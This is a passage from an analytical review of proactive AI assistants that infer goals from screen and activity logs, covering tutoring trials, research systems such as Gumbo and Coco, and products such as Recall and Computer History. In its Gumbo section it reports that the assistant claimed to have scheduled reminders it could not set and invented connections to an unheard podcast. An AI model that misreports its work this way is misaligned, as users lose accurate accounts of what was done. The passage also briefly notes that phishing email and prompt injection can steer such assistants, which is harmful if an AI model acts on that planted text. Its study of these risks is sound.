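The effects were small, and nobody in either experiment received help. The wording also differed in more than who took the initiative, because the offer of help asked the worker to upload data, while the unrequested draft arrived finished. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help, but Harari and Amir didn't vary threat separately, and they acknowledge that a loss of control may also play a part.

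*The New Social Image* (2026) found that people who watched videos of an AI at work imagined feeling more capable when it was less proactive. They gave the lowest ratings to an AI that was both incompetent and proactive. Making the AI more competent may not help, though. Harari and Amir cite Diebel and colleagues (2024), who found that unrequested help reduced people's confidence in their own competence, particularly when the AI was very knowledgeable.

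Harari and Amir propose letting people choose how much initiative an assistant takes in each kind of task. Someone might welcome unrequested help with her expenses but refuse it with the reports her reputation depends on. An activity log would show that she spends hours on the reports, and an assistant could easily mistake this for a sign that she needs help with them.

### People who are learning

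A tutor has to decide when to help a learner and when to let them struggle, because people can learn by struggling. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) calls this the "assistance dilemma". Waiting for learners to ask is also risky, because those who most need help are often the least able to recognise that they need it.

Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, tested three AI tutors with 117 adults who solved calculus problems on paper while a phone above the desk filmed the page. One tutor couldn't see the page, a second could see it when the learner asked a question, and a third could also watch between questions and offer help without being asked. This design separates the benefit of seeing the work from the benefit of volunteering help, which wasn't possible in the first programming trial.

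The third tutor spoke without being asked only to point out a clear and important error and give one hint, or to help a learner who had been stuck on the same step for some time. A pause alone didn't count as being stuck. On average, the tutor sent each learner about four unrequested messages in 35 minutes.

Learners' average test scores rose from 3.3 to 4.6 out of nine, with no detectable difference between the three tutors. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 points, as large as the whole average improvement, so it doesn't establish that the tutors taught equally well. Learners with low initial scores may have gained more from the tutor that spoke up, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis for a larger study.

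The unrequested messages reached people who might otherwise have had no help. Six of the 40 learners with the third tutor never asked it anything, and five of those six received messages from it. Learners who received unrequested help rated it as supportive, and about a third wanted it more often.

Those ratings show that a cautious tutor can avoid annoying people, but not that more help would teach them more. Kotalwar and colleagues caution that learners' preferences need checking against what they learn. They also describe an experiment by Otmani and colleagues on learning from videos, in which a mentor that took the initiative increased interaction but reduced people's sense of choice and control. It made no significant difference to how much they learned.

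### What people say they would accept

*Exploring User Expectations of Proactive AI Systems* (Meurisch, Müller and colleagues, 2020) reports 3,168 responses from 272 people, collected during their daily lives, about how much initiative an assistant should take in various situations. According to Harari and Amir's summary, people wanted an assistant to balance initiative with control, transparency and attention to context. Their expectations also varied with personality and background, so a single default is unlikely to suit everyone.

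Another survey, *May I Interrupt?*, asked people to rate eight imagined situations in which a smart speaker started a conversation. The ratings were surprisingly positive, though participants raised privacy concerns. *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 178 people about assistants that could offer services based on overheard conversations. People were more likely to agree to share a conversation if they didn't consider it sensitive, were comfortable with the service and saw a benefit, and if they already owned a voice assistant.

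The survey can't show whether people who already own an assistant are more accepting because experience has reassured them or because people who worried less were more likely to buy one.

People also find it easier to agree when a situation is imagined. If they read that a smart speaker is offering something useful, they don't have to consider how often it would guess wrongly. An always-listening assistant can't detect whether a conversation is sensitive until it has heard some of it. If people's consent depends on how sensitive the conversation is, the assistant needs a way to ask permission and a way to discard what it has already heard.

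### People in somebody else's log

Recordings often include people other than the person who agreed to them. In *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras*, Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues (2014) studied 36 undergraduates who each wore a phone around their neck that took pictures automatically. When deciding which pictures to share, the wearers tried to protect strangers' privacy, and they were reluctant to share pictures of screens.

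When other researchers repeated the study with groups of wearers, the wearers also tried to protect strangers but did not hold back pictures of screens. They were less willing to share pictures of vices, and more willing to share pictures of people they were talking to than of strangers. A rule about sensitive pictures based on the first study would have been partly wrong for the second.

The later study used a more obvious camera, with a light that flashed occasionally to give bystanders more chance to ask about it. Bystanders reacted even less often than in the original study. That could mean they didn't mind, didn't understand what the device was or didn't want an awkward conversation. In *Lifelogging user study*, Chowdhury, Ferdous and Jose asked directly about bystanders' concerns, in a formal and an informal setting, and concluded that designers should build privacy protection into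 lifelogging applications.

An assistant that reads screens raises the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Someone who sends a colleague a confidential message sees no flashing light to warn her that the colleague's assistant will read it too. The recipient can agree to let the assistant read her own messages, but that doesn't show what the sender would want.

A camera wearer's behaviour is also hard to interpret. She may leave it at home because she thinks the people she is visiting would object, or because she feels badly dressed and doesn't want to draw attention to herself. An assistant should respect the gap in the log in both cases, because it doesn't need to know her reason, but it would misread the second case if it treated every gap as a wish for privacy.

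### Stated comfort and actual use

People's opinions of unrequested help can differ considerably from how they use it. In Kuo and colleagues' study, 66% of the professional developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly, but only 27% called them reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. The assistant was in use on 18 machines on the first day and on eight by the fifth.

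The researchers emphasise that the share of offers people accepted stayed stable through the week. But developers who disliked the assistant may have stopped using it, which would leave a group that liked it more. However, eight of the 18 chose to keep using it after the study ended. The activity data were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the people who praised the assistant were the ones who kept using it.

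Harari and Amir cite a workplace field study by Liao and colleagues (2016) in which people often did not use proactive help. In surveys, by contrast, people rated such help positively, but they were different people judging different systems.

People also say they want controls and then make little use of them. In Chen and colleagues' trial, several students asked for a way to switch suggestions on and off or change how often they appeared. The assistant already had buttons for accepting and deleting suggestions, and across the whole trial students pressed "accept" 69 times and "delete" only six times. Some found the buttons unnecessary or distracting. Although more than half of the students with the pushy version didn't prefer it to ordinary chat, deletions alone would have provided almost no evidence that the assistant was annoying anyone.

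But some people do use a simple switch when it fits the way they work. One of Pu and colleagues' participants already turned off GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as people type, to concentrate and turned it on for inspiration. Another left it on and trained themselves to ignore most of the completions. A log of accepted suggestions would make the second person look like an unenthusiastic user, even though Copilot was useful for the repetitive parts of their work.

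In the mathematics experiment, only people who were willing and able to film their paper with a phone went on to rate the tutor. Before the experiment began, 74 people left after reading about this requirement. Another 52 gave up while setting up the camera, mostly because they had trouble connecting the phone or keeping the page in view. The researchers didn't record why the first group left, so privacy may not have been the reason.

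### Where the trials agree

People respond better to help when they have just finished something, such as a last edit or a set of changes to a program. The finished step has to be large enough, since students ignored many of the messages that followed a single block of code. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), however, writers judged timing more by whether a suggestion matched what they were trying to do at that moment than by which action had come just before it.

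How help is presented also matters. Those writers found suggestions unobtrusive when they appeared at the side of the page and faded away. Presentation may also help explain why Chen and colleagues' students mostly liked suggestions that came after only five seconds of inactivity, while Pu and colleagues' students disliked an assistant that waited 30 seconds. Chen's students saw a line of text they could leave closed, while Pu's got messages and sometimes changes to their code. Users also favored restraint, preferring less frequent suggestions and giving good ratings to a tutor that waited by default.

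Experience is a less reliable guide to how much help people want. *When May I Help You?* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups solved puzzles with a robot. On one puzzle, people who had used robots before took less than half as long when the robot volunteered help, but they rated it as less intelligent than a robot that waited. One of the statistical tests also suggested they felt more discomfort. People new to robots felt less discomfort with the robot that volunteered. The subgroups were small, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference by programming experience. An assistant shouldn't assume that beginners want more help and experts want less.

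None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether people get used to unrequested help, come to resent it or lose skills. In an hour-long laboratory session, people may find the help more annoying because it is unfamiliar, or less annoying than they would after months of it. Participants paid to solve a problem also have less reason to switch the assistant off.

The laboratory trials also gave people their goals. The students had tests to pass and the learners had calculus problems to solve, so the assistant mainly had to judge how and when to help. An assistant working from a log of someone's ordinary week would have to infer the goal as well. A well-timed, polite offer to help the woman with her tax form would still be a false alarm if she was only copying figures from it into a mortgage application.

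## Trials of assistants that learn from screen activity

Several research teams have built assistants that try to infer a person's goals from records of their everyday computer or phone use. Their trials measure how often the guesses are right and how often people welcome the resulting help.

### From screenshots to statements about a person

The system in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* takes a screenshot whenever the user types or clicks, and a vision model describes what was on the screen and what the user did. A language model reads the description, writes out its reasoning and draws a conclusion, which the researchers call a proposition. In one example, the screenshots showed the first author switching between a draft paper and a video of ice cream recipes. The model concluded, "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing."

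The model also gives each proposition a confidence from 1 to 10 and a decay score for how quickly it should go out of date. When the system ranks propositions by relevance, it multiplies the relevance of each by

$$e^{-2\alpha d}$$

where $\alpha$ is the decay score on a scale from 0 to 1 and $d$ is the proposition's age in days. With a score of 0.1, a proposition keeps 82% of its weight after a day and 25% after a week. However, the paper is inconsistent about which way the score runs. It gives "is a Ph.D. student" a score of 1.0 as an example of slow decay, but under the formula that proposition would lose 86% of its weight in a day. "Is debugging a memory leak", with a score of 0.6, would lose only 70%. The mistake may be confined to the paper, but anyone copying the design should check it.

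Each new proposition triggers a search for related ones. A language model labels the results as identical, similar or unrelated, then revises the similar ones using all the evidence. After the author sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the model had two propositions about this, each with a confidence of 6. It combined them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

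The second observation is good evidence that the author likes ice cream recipes, but "distracted" is a judgement, which the author happened to agree with. Someone else might see two minutes of recipes as a well-earned break, and for that person the revision would have made the model more critical and more certain.

Before the model draws conclusions from an observation, a privacy audit checks whether the user would want the system to have it. The audit takes into account the kind of information, whom it concerns, who would receive it and the user's past habits. It should block a banking password, for example. The user can also edit or delete propositions.

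### A test on two hundred emails

To test the propositions, the researchers had 18 people feed the system their last 200 emails. Each person judged 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. They rated 76% of the full system's propositions as accurate, including all those with a confidence of 10. The simpler versions scored 73% and 74%, so retrieval and revision made little difference to accuracy. Participants still preferred the full system's propositions.

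Some propositions were specific, such as that notifications from Academia.edu annoyed one participant. Others would fit almost anyone, such as that a participant "is aware of the risks associated with investing". The researchers could have measured the effect of such general propositions by mixing in propositions based on a stranger's inbox.

They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the proposition was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, much better than the 0.36 scored by the version without retrieval. But giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76, the overall success rate, would have scored $0.76\times 0.24\approx 0.18$, so the system's confidence scores were barely more informative than that rate. Most of the error came from underconfidence,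 which is safer than overconfidence in an assistant that might act on the propositions.

Participants flagged seven of the full system's 180 propositions as privacy violations that the audit had let through. One person, who flagged two, was surprised to see friends' names. Another, who flagged three, found that the system had drawn a fairly confident proposition about their interests from a phishing email. This means a stranger can change what an assistant infers about someone by writing to them.

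### Five days with Gumbo

The assistant Gumbo uses these propositions to make suggestions. For each new proposition, a language model drafts five suggestions and estimates how likely the user is to value them, how much they would help, and how bad a false alarm or a missed need would be. Gumbo then applies Horvitz's expected-value rule. So many suggestions still passed that the researchers added a limit of one a minute. When Gumbo can carry out a suggestion without irreversible effects, for example by searching for a suit to rent, it does so and shows the result.

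Five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days, and it made no suggestions on the first day. All five knew the researchers or knew someone who did, and one said they would never have installed it otherwise. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One received a moving plan that accounted for their budget, roommate and moving date, although half of their conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. Another, who usually explores a new idea by outlining a paper about it, found that Gumbo had already written the outline. A third, who enjoyed planning trips, was pleased that Gumbo offered ideas for a honeymoon instead of a complete itinerary.

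A further 21% of suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, which it could not do. It also suggested things that people were already doing or had finished. Another participant had been putting off listening to a podcast. Gumbo claimed to find connections between the podcast and their research without having listened to it. The participant called the connections "total garbage" but finally listened to the podcast and worked on the ideas for hours. They almost preferred this to a successful summary because Gumbo hadn't done the thinking for them.

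Participants rated 79% of the propositions as accurate, about the same as in the email test, but the Brier score was worse, at 0.28. Assigning every proposition a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The errors again came mainly from too little confidence. An assistant could correct for this, but until it does, its confidence scores are a poor basis for deciding when to interrupt someone.

An accurate proposition could also be unwelcome. The system concluded that one participant was struggling to fix bugs, and the participant found such statements judgemental. Another felt "so validated" when the system concluded that they were under pressure from unread emails. A third would have hidden any proposition about their abilities, even a true one, and kept only the suggestions. The first participant also objected that the privacy audit treated sensitive topics as safe to record if the participant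 had discussed them with other people.

### Coco's yes-or-no decision

Coco, the desktop assistant built by Shao and colleagues, adapts the same kind of propositions for its memory but uses a simpler method to decide when to help. Every few seconds, a model called the Observer processes recent screenshots and relevant memories. It writes a short description, a guess at the user's immediate goal and a reason, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether Coco should offer help. It is instructed to answer yes only when the benefit clearly outweighs the disruption of interrupting, which is roughly the comparison in Horvitz's rule, but without numbers.

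If the answer is yes, a second model prepares the help, and a small pop-up appears with a button labelled "Help me with this". The user sees the full suggestion only if she clicks the button. The Observer runs on her own hardware, but the second model currently works better in the cloud, so some of what Coco stores about her may leave the device.

Coco learns from what the user does after the Observer judges whether she needs help. If the Observer says yes and she clicks the pop-up, Coco treats the answer as correct, but if she closes the pop-up or lets it disappear, Coco treats the answer as a mistake. If she asks for help just after the Observer has said no, Coco counts a missed need.

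Coco learns from a mistake by having a model rewrite the Observer's notes to match the corrected answer. The model is instructed to treat that answer as authoritative and, after a rejected offer, to remove unsupported claims that the user was struggling. The rewritten notes may enter Coco's long-term memory. Suppose the woman with the tax form is stuck but closes the pop-up because her phone is ringing. Coco's memory could then record that she was making good progress, and Coco could judge her next visit to the form on that basis.

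Coco can use the corrected examples to fine-tune the Observer, or it can turn them into at most 50 written rules and add those to the Observer's instructions. Shao and colleagues gave users the version with written rules.

### Results on OSWorld-Persona

Shao and colleagues first tested Coco on simulated users. They used a language model to label, moment by moment, whether each of four invented people would want help during recordings of 108 long computer tasks. One hands repetitive work to AI whenever possible, another wants to delegate whole subtasks, a third wants guidance when stuck, and the fourth likes occasional drafts to edit. The benchmark, OSWorld-Persona, has 3,279 labelled moments, 1,000 of them in the test set.

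The table compares three models before training and after training with whichever of Coco's two learning methods worked better for each. All figures are averages over the four personas. The false-alarm rate appears to be how often the assistant offered help, counting only moments when help was unwanted.

| Model | Needs met | Offers wanted | False-alarm rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B, untrained | 17% | 42% | 5% | 0.19 |
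| Qwen-3.5-9B with Coco's rules | 49% | 48% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, untrained | 19% | 39% | 9% | 0.18 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B with Coco's rules | 38% | 57% | 13% | 0.43 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, untrained | 8% | 41% | 4% | 0.12 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, fine-tuned | 32% | 49% | 22% | 0.35 |

The false-alarm rate rose fivefold for the smaller Qwen model, though Shao and colleagues call the rise in false alarms slight. The F1 scores are also less impressive than they look, because an assistant that offered help at every moment would have scored about 0.44, based on the published counts of wanted and unwanted help. Two of the three trained models scored lower than that.

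Accuracy is a fairer measure here. Always offering help would have been right at 35% of moments, and never offering it at 65%. The trained models in the table were right at about 78%, so they had learned something about when to offer help. But for the smaller Qwen model, nearly all the improvement in F1 came from the two personas who want a lot of help. The score stayed at 0.39 for the persona who wants guidance when stuck, and rose only from 0.18 to 0.21 for the one who likes occasional drafts. Coco learned much more about who wants frequent help than about when to help someone who seldom wants it.

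### A week with ten users

Ten people then used Coco for a week during their everyday work. An offer counted as welcome if the user gave it a thumbs-up, and as a false alarm if they gave it a thumbs-down or left the pop-up unopened. A request made while Coco was silent counted as a missed need. The average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515.

On the first day, six of the ten people scored zero because Coco made no suggestions that helped them. The overall average was 0.199, so the other four must have averaged about 0.50. The rise therefore probably reflects Coco becoming useful to people it hadn't helped at first. There is less evidence that it improved for those it already helped.

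The trial had no comparison group using a version that didn't learn. F1 can also rise when the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose Coco makes ten offers in a day, of which three are welcome, and the user asks for help five times while it is silent. F1 is $6/18\approx 0.33$. If she makes no requests the next day and all else is the same, F1 rises to $6/13\approx 0.46$, even if she stopped asking because she had given up on Coco. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted missed needs, since people can want help without asking for it.

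The participants' data stayed private, so the only published example of what Coco learned comes from one of the researchers, who used it for a week. By day 2 it had learned crude rules, such as that it could often help when a "TODO" was visible and should stay silent when it saw technical output. By day 5 it distinguished filling in a TODO, when the researcher wanted help, from scrolling through the whole document to check it. By day 7 it had also learned that the researcher welcomed help writing missing text but preferred to insert verified material personally.

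These rules are much more precise than anything most people would put in a settings menu, and a user can read them and disagree. But they come from a single person who knew how the system worked. Coco lets people edit its rules, but Shao and colleagues switched this off during the study to see what it learned by itself. Several participants wanted to see more of what it had learned and have more say in it.

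### When acceptance counts as success

Coco treats a click as proof that it was right to speak up, so it learns what people engage with. This may differ from what they endorse, as it does on social media.

Suppose a student accepts 80 of 100 offers to write a paragraph for her and 50 of 100 offers to quiz her on what she is reading. After the exam, she is glad she accepted 30 of the paragraphs and 45 of the quizzes. In this invented example, the quizzes helped her more, but Coco would learn to make more offers when she had a paragraph to write and fewer when she was reading. One of the ten participants in the trial did accept an offer of quiz questions and kept using them. Coco learned to offer them at better times, which it could do only because she liked them straight away.

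One participant in Gumbo's trial spent time watching people play video games online. Gumbo inferred which game characters interested the participant from where they paused and what they replayed, then recommended other streamers who used those characters. The participant watched some of these streamers. That may have been what they wanted, but they might equally have watched if they had been trying to cut down on watching streams.

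*Creating General User Models* warns that an accurate model could help people indulge in things that aren't good for them, such as cancelling meetings with an adviser to make more ice cream. Shao and colleagues warn that continual learning may reinforce undesirable habits, and call for measuring learning, agency and lasting benefit as well as acceptance.

Gumbo's participants rated its suggestions at the end of the trial, which gave them some time to reflect, but only a few days. A stronger test would be to ask them weeks later about a random sample of suggestions, including ones they had dismissed.

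### Predicting the next action

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict people's next actions, which can be checked against what they did. The data came from the phones of 20 people over four weeks in 2021 and included 1.9 million screenshots from about 1,800 hours of use. A vision model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. For each person, the researchers trained a separate model on the first two weeks and tested it on the last.

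The LongNAP system reads a person's last 16 actions and writes a guess about what is going on. It uses this guess to search its notes on earlier occasions, then revises the guess and predicts the next eight actions. Another language model compares the prediction with what the person did and scores the similarity from 0 to 1. Training makes high-scoring predictions more likely.

LongNAP's average score was 0.38, against 0.27 for the best alternative. About 17% of its predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means that the main actions were right even if details or their order were wrong. Among the 10% of predictions it was most confident in, 26% scored that high. This is impressive, since a person can do thousands of things next, but it would still be wrong most of the time. Some people were much easier to predict than others, and one of the highest scores was for someone who used their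 phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys.

Even perfect predictions of people's actions wouldn't show which actions they want help with. Shaikh and colleagues illustrate the prediction task with someone who has snoozed an alarm three times. The model predicts that the person will snooze it again, and an assistant that acted on this prediction would snooze the alarm itself. The researchers have released a demonstration called SleepWalk, in which an AI agent carries out the predicted actions. They acknowledge that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate.

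Someone can also endorse an action and still not want to delegate it. The Gumbo participant who enjoyed planning trips would probably have spent the evening planning one, and a good model would have predicted this. But finishing the itinerary for them would have taken away the part they liked.

The method also favours what people would have done anyway. Some of the suggestions that Gumbo's users valued most met needs they hadn't thought of. A model that learns by matching a person's next action would score badly for such a suggestion, because the person wasn't about to do it. If the woman with the tax form doesn't know that her income is too low to require filing, the best prediction is that she will open the form a sixth time, but the most helpful suggestion would be to tell her that she doesn't have to file.

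An assistant could still use predictions to prepare. If it predicts that she will open the form tonight, it could find last year's return and have it ready without showing her anything. A wrong prediction would waste some computing time but wouldn't interrupt her.

### Asking people when they would have wanted help

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge their own recordings instead of inferring what they wanted from what they did next. Twenty volunteers in five cities recorded 92 hours of daily life with smart glasses or a chest camera, along with sound, movement and location from a phone. They then watched the recordings and marked the periods in which they would have accepted help, and what kind. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, so an assistant usually has some time to decide when to offer help.

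The volunteers also wrote short statements about themselves, saying, for example, that they were careful about prices or preferred the metro. When Yang and colleagues removed these statements, ProAgent's F1 score fell by 15.1%, mainly because it missed more needs. This is good evidence that an assistant should combine what people say with what it observes. But the statements can be too general. ProAgent offered to compare prices for a user who wanted this only for expensive items such as electronics.

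ProAgent also checks whether the wearer is looking steadily at something before it displays a reminder, and it suppresses near-duplicates. Without these two checks, it displayed nearly twice as many reminders but F1 hardly changed, so a researcher looking only at F1 would have missed the benefit of the checks.

In a separate user study, 85% of 20 participants were satisfied with ProAgent and willing to use it in daily life. The volunteers' marks on their own recordings are more informative because they concern particular moments. But the volunteers made these marks afterward, using a list of common services, so they may have overlooked unusual needs. They also knew how each situation had turned out. Someone who remembers missing a bus may say she would have accepted a reminder that she would have dismissed at the time.

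In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 54 novices describe their thoughts while using programs such as Photoshop and Excel. They collected 120 recordings totaling 67.5 hours, then showed eight AI models short clips without the sound.

The models had to decide whether the person needed help and, if so, which of four kinds of help would suit. The best model chose the right kind 55% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy on whether the person needed help ranged from 34% to 70%. Since people needed help in 66% of the clips, always answering yes would have beaten all but one of the models. The models often mistook signs of trouble, such as repeated clicks and undone actions, for deliberate progress. Most of the models were released in 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better.

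When the researchers gave GPT-4o a label for the user's state, such as frustrated or exploring, its accuracy in judging whether the user needed help rose from 50% to 88%. When they also gave the models the user's immediate goal, the best score for choosing the kind of help rose from 55% to 83%, and the weakest model improved by 50 percentage points.

But the labels came mainly from what people had said aloud. An assistant that only watches the screen would have to infer them, and the best model identified the person's state, from nine possibilities, only 45% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence for letting people say what they are trying to do than for watching them more closely. A short question such as "are you stuck, or just trying things out?" could provide much of the same information.

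### What simulated users can settle

Recruiting people who will let an assistant watch their screens is slow, and the ethics board for the Gumbo trial allowed only five participants. Trials can include many more users by simulating them. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* used language models to play 1,000 people, drawn from a pool that matches census data, through a week of activities each. The researchers trained an assistant on the personas' reactions to its offers. The assistant then adapted to each real user by using simple feedback to adjust the model's internal activity, without retraining it.

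In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted. The study suggests that simulated reactions can give an assistant a reasonable starting point, which would have helped the six people who found Coco useless on its first day. Simulation also lets researchers repeat the same week with a different assistant and test situations that are rare or risky in real life, without collecting private data.

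The researchers checked that the personas' daily activities matched statistics on how people spend their time, but this doesn't show that the personas' preferences are realistic. A persona may cook dinner at the usual hour and still react to an interruption in a way that few real people would. The researchers acknowledge that simulated behaviour depends on the underlying model, the instructions and the design of the personas.

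OSWorld-Persona has a similar weakness. Shao and colleagues kept a label only if the model gave the same answer in two further runs, and human reviewers checked the cases in which the model had labeled the persona as wanting help. The repeated runs showed that the model was consistent, and the reviewers confirmed that something on the screen could justify offering help. Neither check involved asking people whether they wanted help with their own on-screen work.

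A simulated user also faces no real consequences, such as a penalty when an assistant fills in a tax form badly or regret after watching too many videos. A researcher can instruct the model to express regret about some of its choices, but how often it does so will reflect the instructions and its training text. A large simulation would repeat the same assumption for every user and give a very precise answer that could be wrong for everyone.

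Simulation is more useful for testing whether an assistant can recover preferences that researchers specified in advance. For example, they could create two personas with the same late-night video habit, one who enjoys it and one who acts on impulse. If an assistant treats both the same after a simulated month, its method cannot tell enjoyment from impulse, and trying it on real people won't fix that. If it distinguishes them, researchers would still need to ask real people, preferably the next day, which persona they resemble.

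## Products of 2024 to 2026 and the rules their makers set

Most of the assistants in those trials reached no more than a few dozen people. Commercial products now do similar things for anyone with the right subscription, and their makers have had to decide things like how long to keep a record and which actions need permission. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have also published rules for how their models should work out what people want.

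### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new line of Windows laptops. Recall took frequent screenshots and made them searchable, as Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* describes. Someone who half remembered a chart could type a rough description and find the screenshot that showed it. Gordon Bell had built something similar for himself, but Microsoft meant Recall for ordinary laptop owners and planned to turn it on by default.

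Security researchers found that an early version of Microsoft's Recall kept the text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database, which other software running on the same account could read. In June 2024 Microsoft made Recall opt-in and postponed its general release, which came in April 2025. Recall now encrypts its records, keeps them on the laptop and requires a face, fingerprint or PIN to view them. It is also designed to leave out passwords and card numbers, and people can exclude apps and websites.

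These changes address the security complaint but don't give anyone a reason to turn Recall on. In Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*, Cale Hunt says he has several computers that can run Recall and leaves it off on all of them. He dislikes the idea of AI taking pictures of what he does, even if the data never leaves the machine, and he hasn't yet wished he had the feature. The second reason is weaker, because someone who has never had a searchable record may not notice when one would have helped.

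### Chronicle

Recall mostly responds to its owner's searches. OpenAI's Chronicle, a 2026 research preview, summarised a similar record of a person's screen activity for Codex, the company's coding agent, so that people could make short requests without explaining the background. If a programmer typed "fix this error", Codex could work out which error she meant. When a file or a Slack conversation would be a better source, Codex used the summary only to find it and then read the original.

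This is one of the safer uses of an activity log. The programmer has said what she wants, and Codex uses the log only to fill in a detail. If Codex picks the wrong error, she will probably notice when she sees the answer.

Chronicle handled data less cautiously than Recall. It sent selected screenshots, text extracted from them and file locations to OpenAI's servers for summarising. OpenAI said that it did not keep the screenshots on its servers unless the law required it, and did not train models on them. The summaries were saved on the user's computer as unencrypted text files. When Codex later used a summary in a conversation, OpenAI could use that text to improve its models if the user's settings allowed it. The screenshots also stayed on the user's computer. Chronicle deleted those more than six hours old, but only while it was running.

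### Computer History

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which records clicks, typing and switches between apps instead of taking screenshots. Hunt calls it "its own little keylogger". *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Computer History also collects context from the Mac's accessibility system, which lets tools such as screen readers describe what is in a window. So the record can include some of what a person was looking at as well as what she did.

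Computer History is off by default. In a company, an employee can opt in only after an administrator allows it, and the administrator can't turn it on for her. The employee chooses which apps and websites to include, and it never records private browsing. She can pause it or delete single entries, the last ten minutes, hour or day, or everything. It was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK at first, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes announced it for business users there a week later.

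OpenAI overstated what the feature can do in its launch post, which Hunt reproduces, by promising that ChatGPT could "learn from everything you do on your computer". OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* correctly explains that ChatGPT can use only the activity that Computer History captured. Someone who believed the launch post might see an empty afternoon in the timeline and conclude that she had done nothing, when she had spent it in an app she had excluded.

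The raw events stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours, while the summaries stay until the user deletes them. After two days, the user can't check a summary against the events behind it. Similarly, a ChatGPT user can't check a memory after deleting the chat it came from.

### One summary in detail

The sample in MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* shows what the summaries are like. Computer History produced an entry every ten minutes while the reviewer was writing his article. One entry recorded that he had edited a particular file, looked at OpenAI's documentation, exchanged messages with a colleague it identified by name, and selected a screenshot to upload.

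The entry recorded that the screenshot was waiting to upload and that Computer History had not observed the upload finish. An assistant that tracked whether it had seen an action finish could avoid telling someone that she had submitted her tax form when she had only opened it. The entry also described a visit to the ChatGPT settings as "likely related" to the article. That was probably right, and the word "likely" lets readers know it was a guess.

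Checking entries like this would take more time than most people have. The sample ran to almost 700 words. At six entries an hour, an eight-hour day would produce 48 entries, or about 33,600 words if they were all that long. The user can open and correct any entry, but she would have to know which one was wrong. Searching for statements about her, such as what she is bad at or avoids, would be more practical than reading the whole timeline.

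The reviewer had used Computer History for only a few hours. It correctly answered his questions about what he had worked on that day. When he asked Codex to send a draft to his colleague, it found the file and attached it to the right conversation. The new Siri instead pasted the draft's text into the message, including formatting codes. Both assistants understood that he wanted to send the draft, but only Codex met his unstated wish to send it as a file. He wants to return to Computer History after using it for longer, since a few contrived examples won't reveal its value or limits.

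### Suggested automations

Some timeline entries come with a suggested automation or "skill", a set of instructions that ChatGPT can reuse, based on work the user has repeated. If someone copies sales figures into a spreadsheet every Monday, ChatGPT might suggest automating the task.

But she may prefer to copy the figures by hand because that is when she notices a bad week. The suggestion does little harm if she can leave it unopened in the timeline. An automation she accepted and forgot could do more harm, because she might stop looking at the figures without deciding to.

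OpenAI's Record & Replay, released in June 2026, also creates skills, but it doesn't have to guess what the user wants to automate. The user demonstrates a task once, and Codex turns the demonstration into a skill. Because she chooses the task and knows she is being recorded, the recording is closer to a request than to an activity log. Codex still has to infer which details matter, such as whether to use the same file every week or the newest one. The drawback is that the user has to think of recording the task. The MacStories reviewer writes that many automations never get made because stopping to build one interrupts the work, and he looks forward to finishing a task and then telling ChatGPT to turn it into a skill. That would combine the two methods, since the user would decide what to automate and the steps would come from the activity log.

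### Other people's messages

OpenAI advises users to turn Computer History off while they communicate with other people, unless those other people have expressly consented beforehand. The MacStories reviewer appreciated the advice but doubted many users would follow it, even though pausing takes one click in the menu bar.

The advice is hard to follow because messages arrive during other work. Someone who writes a report while answering colleagues would have to pause and restart the recording all day, or ask permission from everyone who might write to her. Excluding every messaging app is easier and more reliable, but it removes some of the most useful context, since a colleague's message is often the reason for the next hour's work. OpenAI leaves this choice to the user, who benefits from the record, although the people who write to her also lose some privacy.

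Outsiders can affect the record too. A phishing email led one of the experimental systems to a false conclusion about a participant's interests. OpenAI warns that Computer History raises the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text written to look like instructions, placed in a website or message, to try to make the assistant do something.

### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an agent with its own computer and browser in the cloud, and it keeps working after its user closes the chat. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using one to delegating work to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff".

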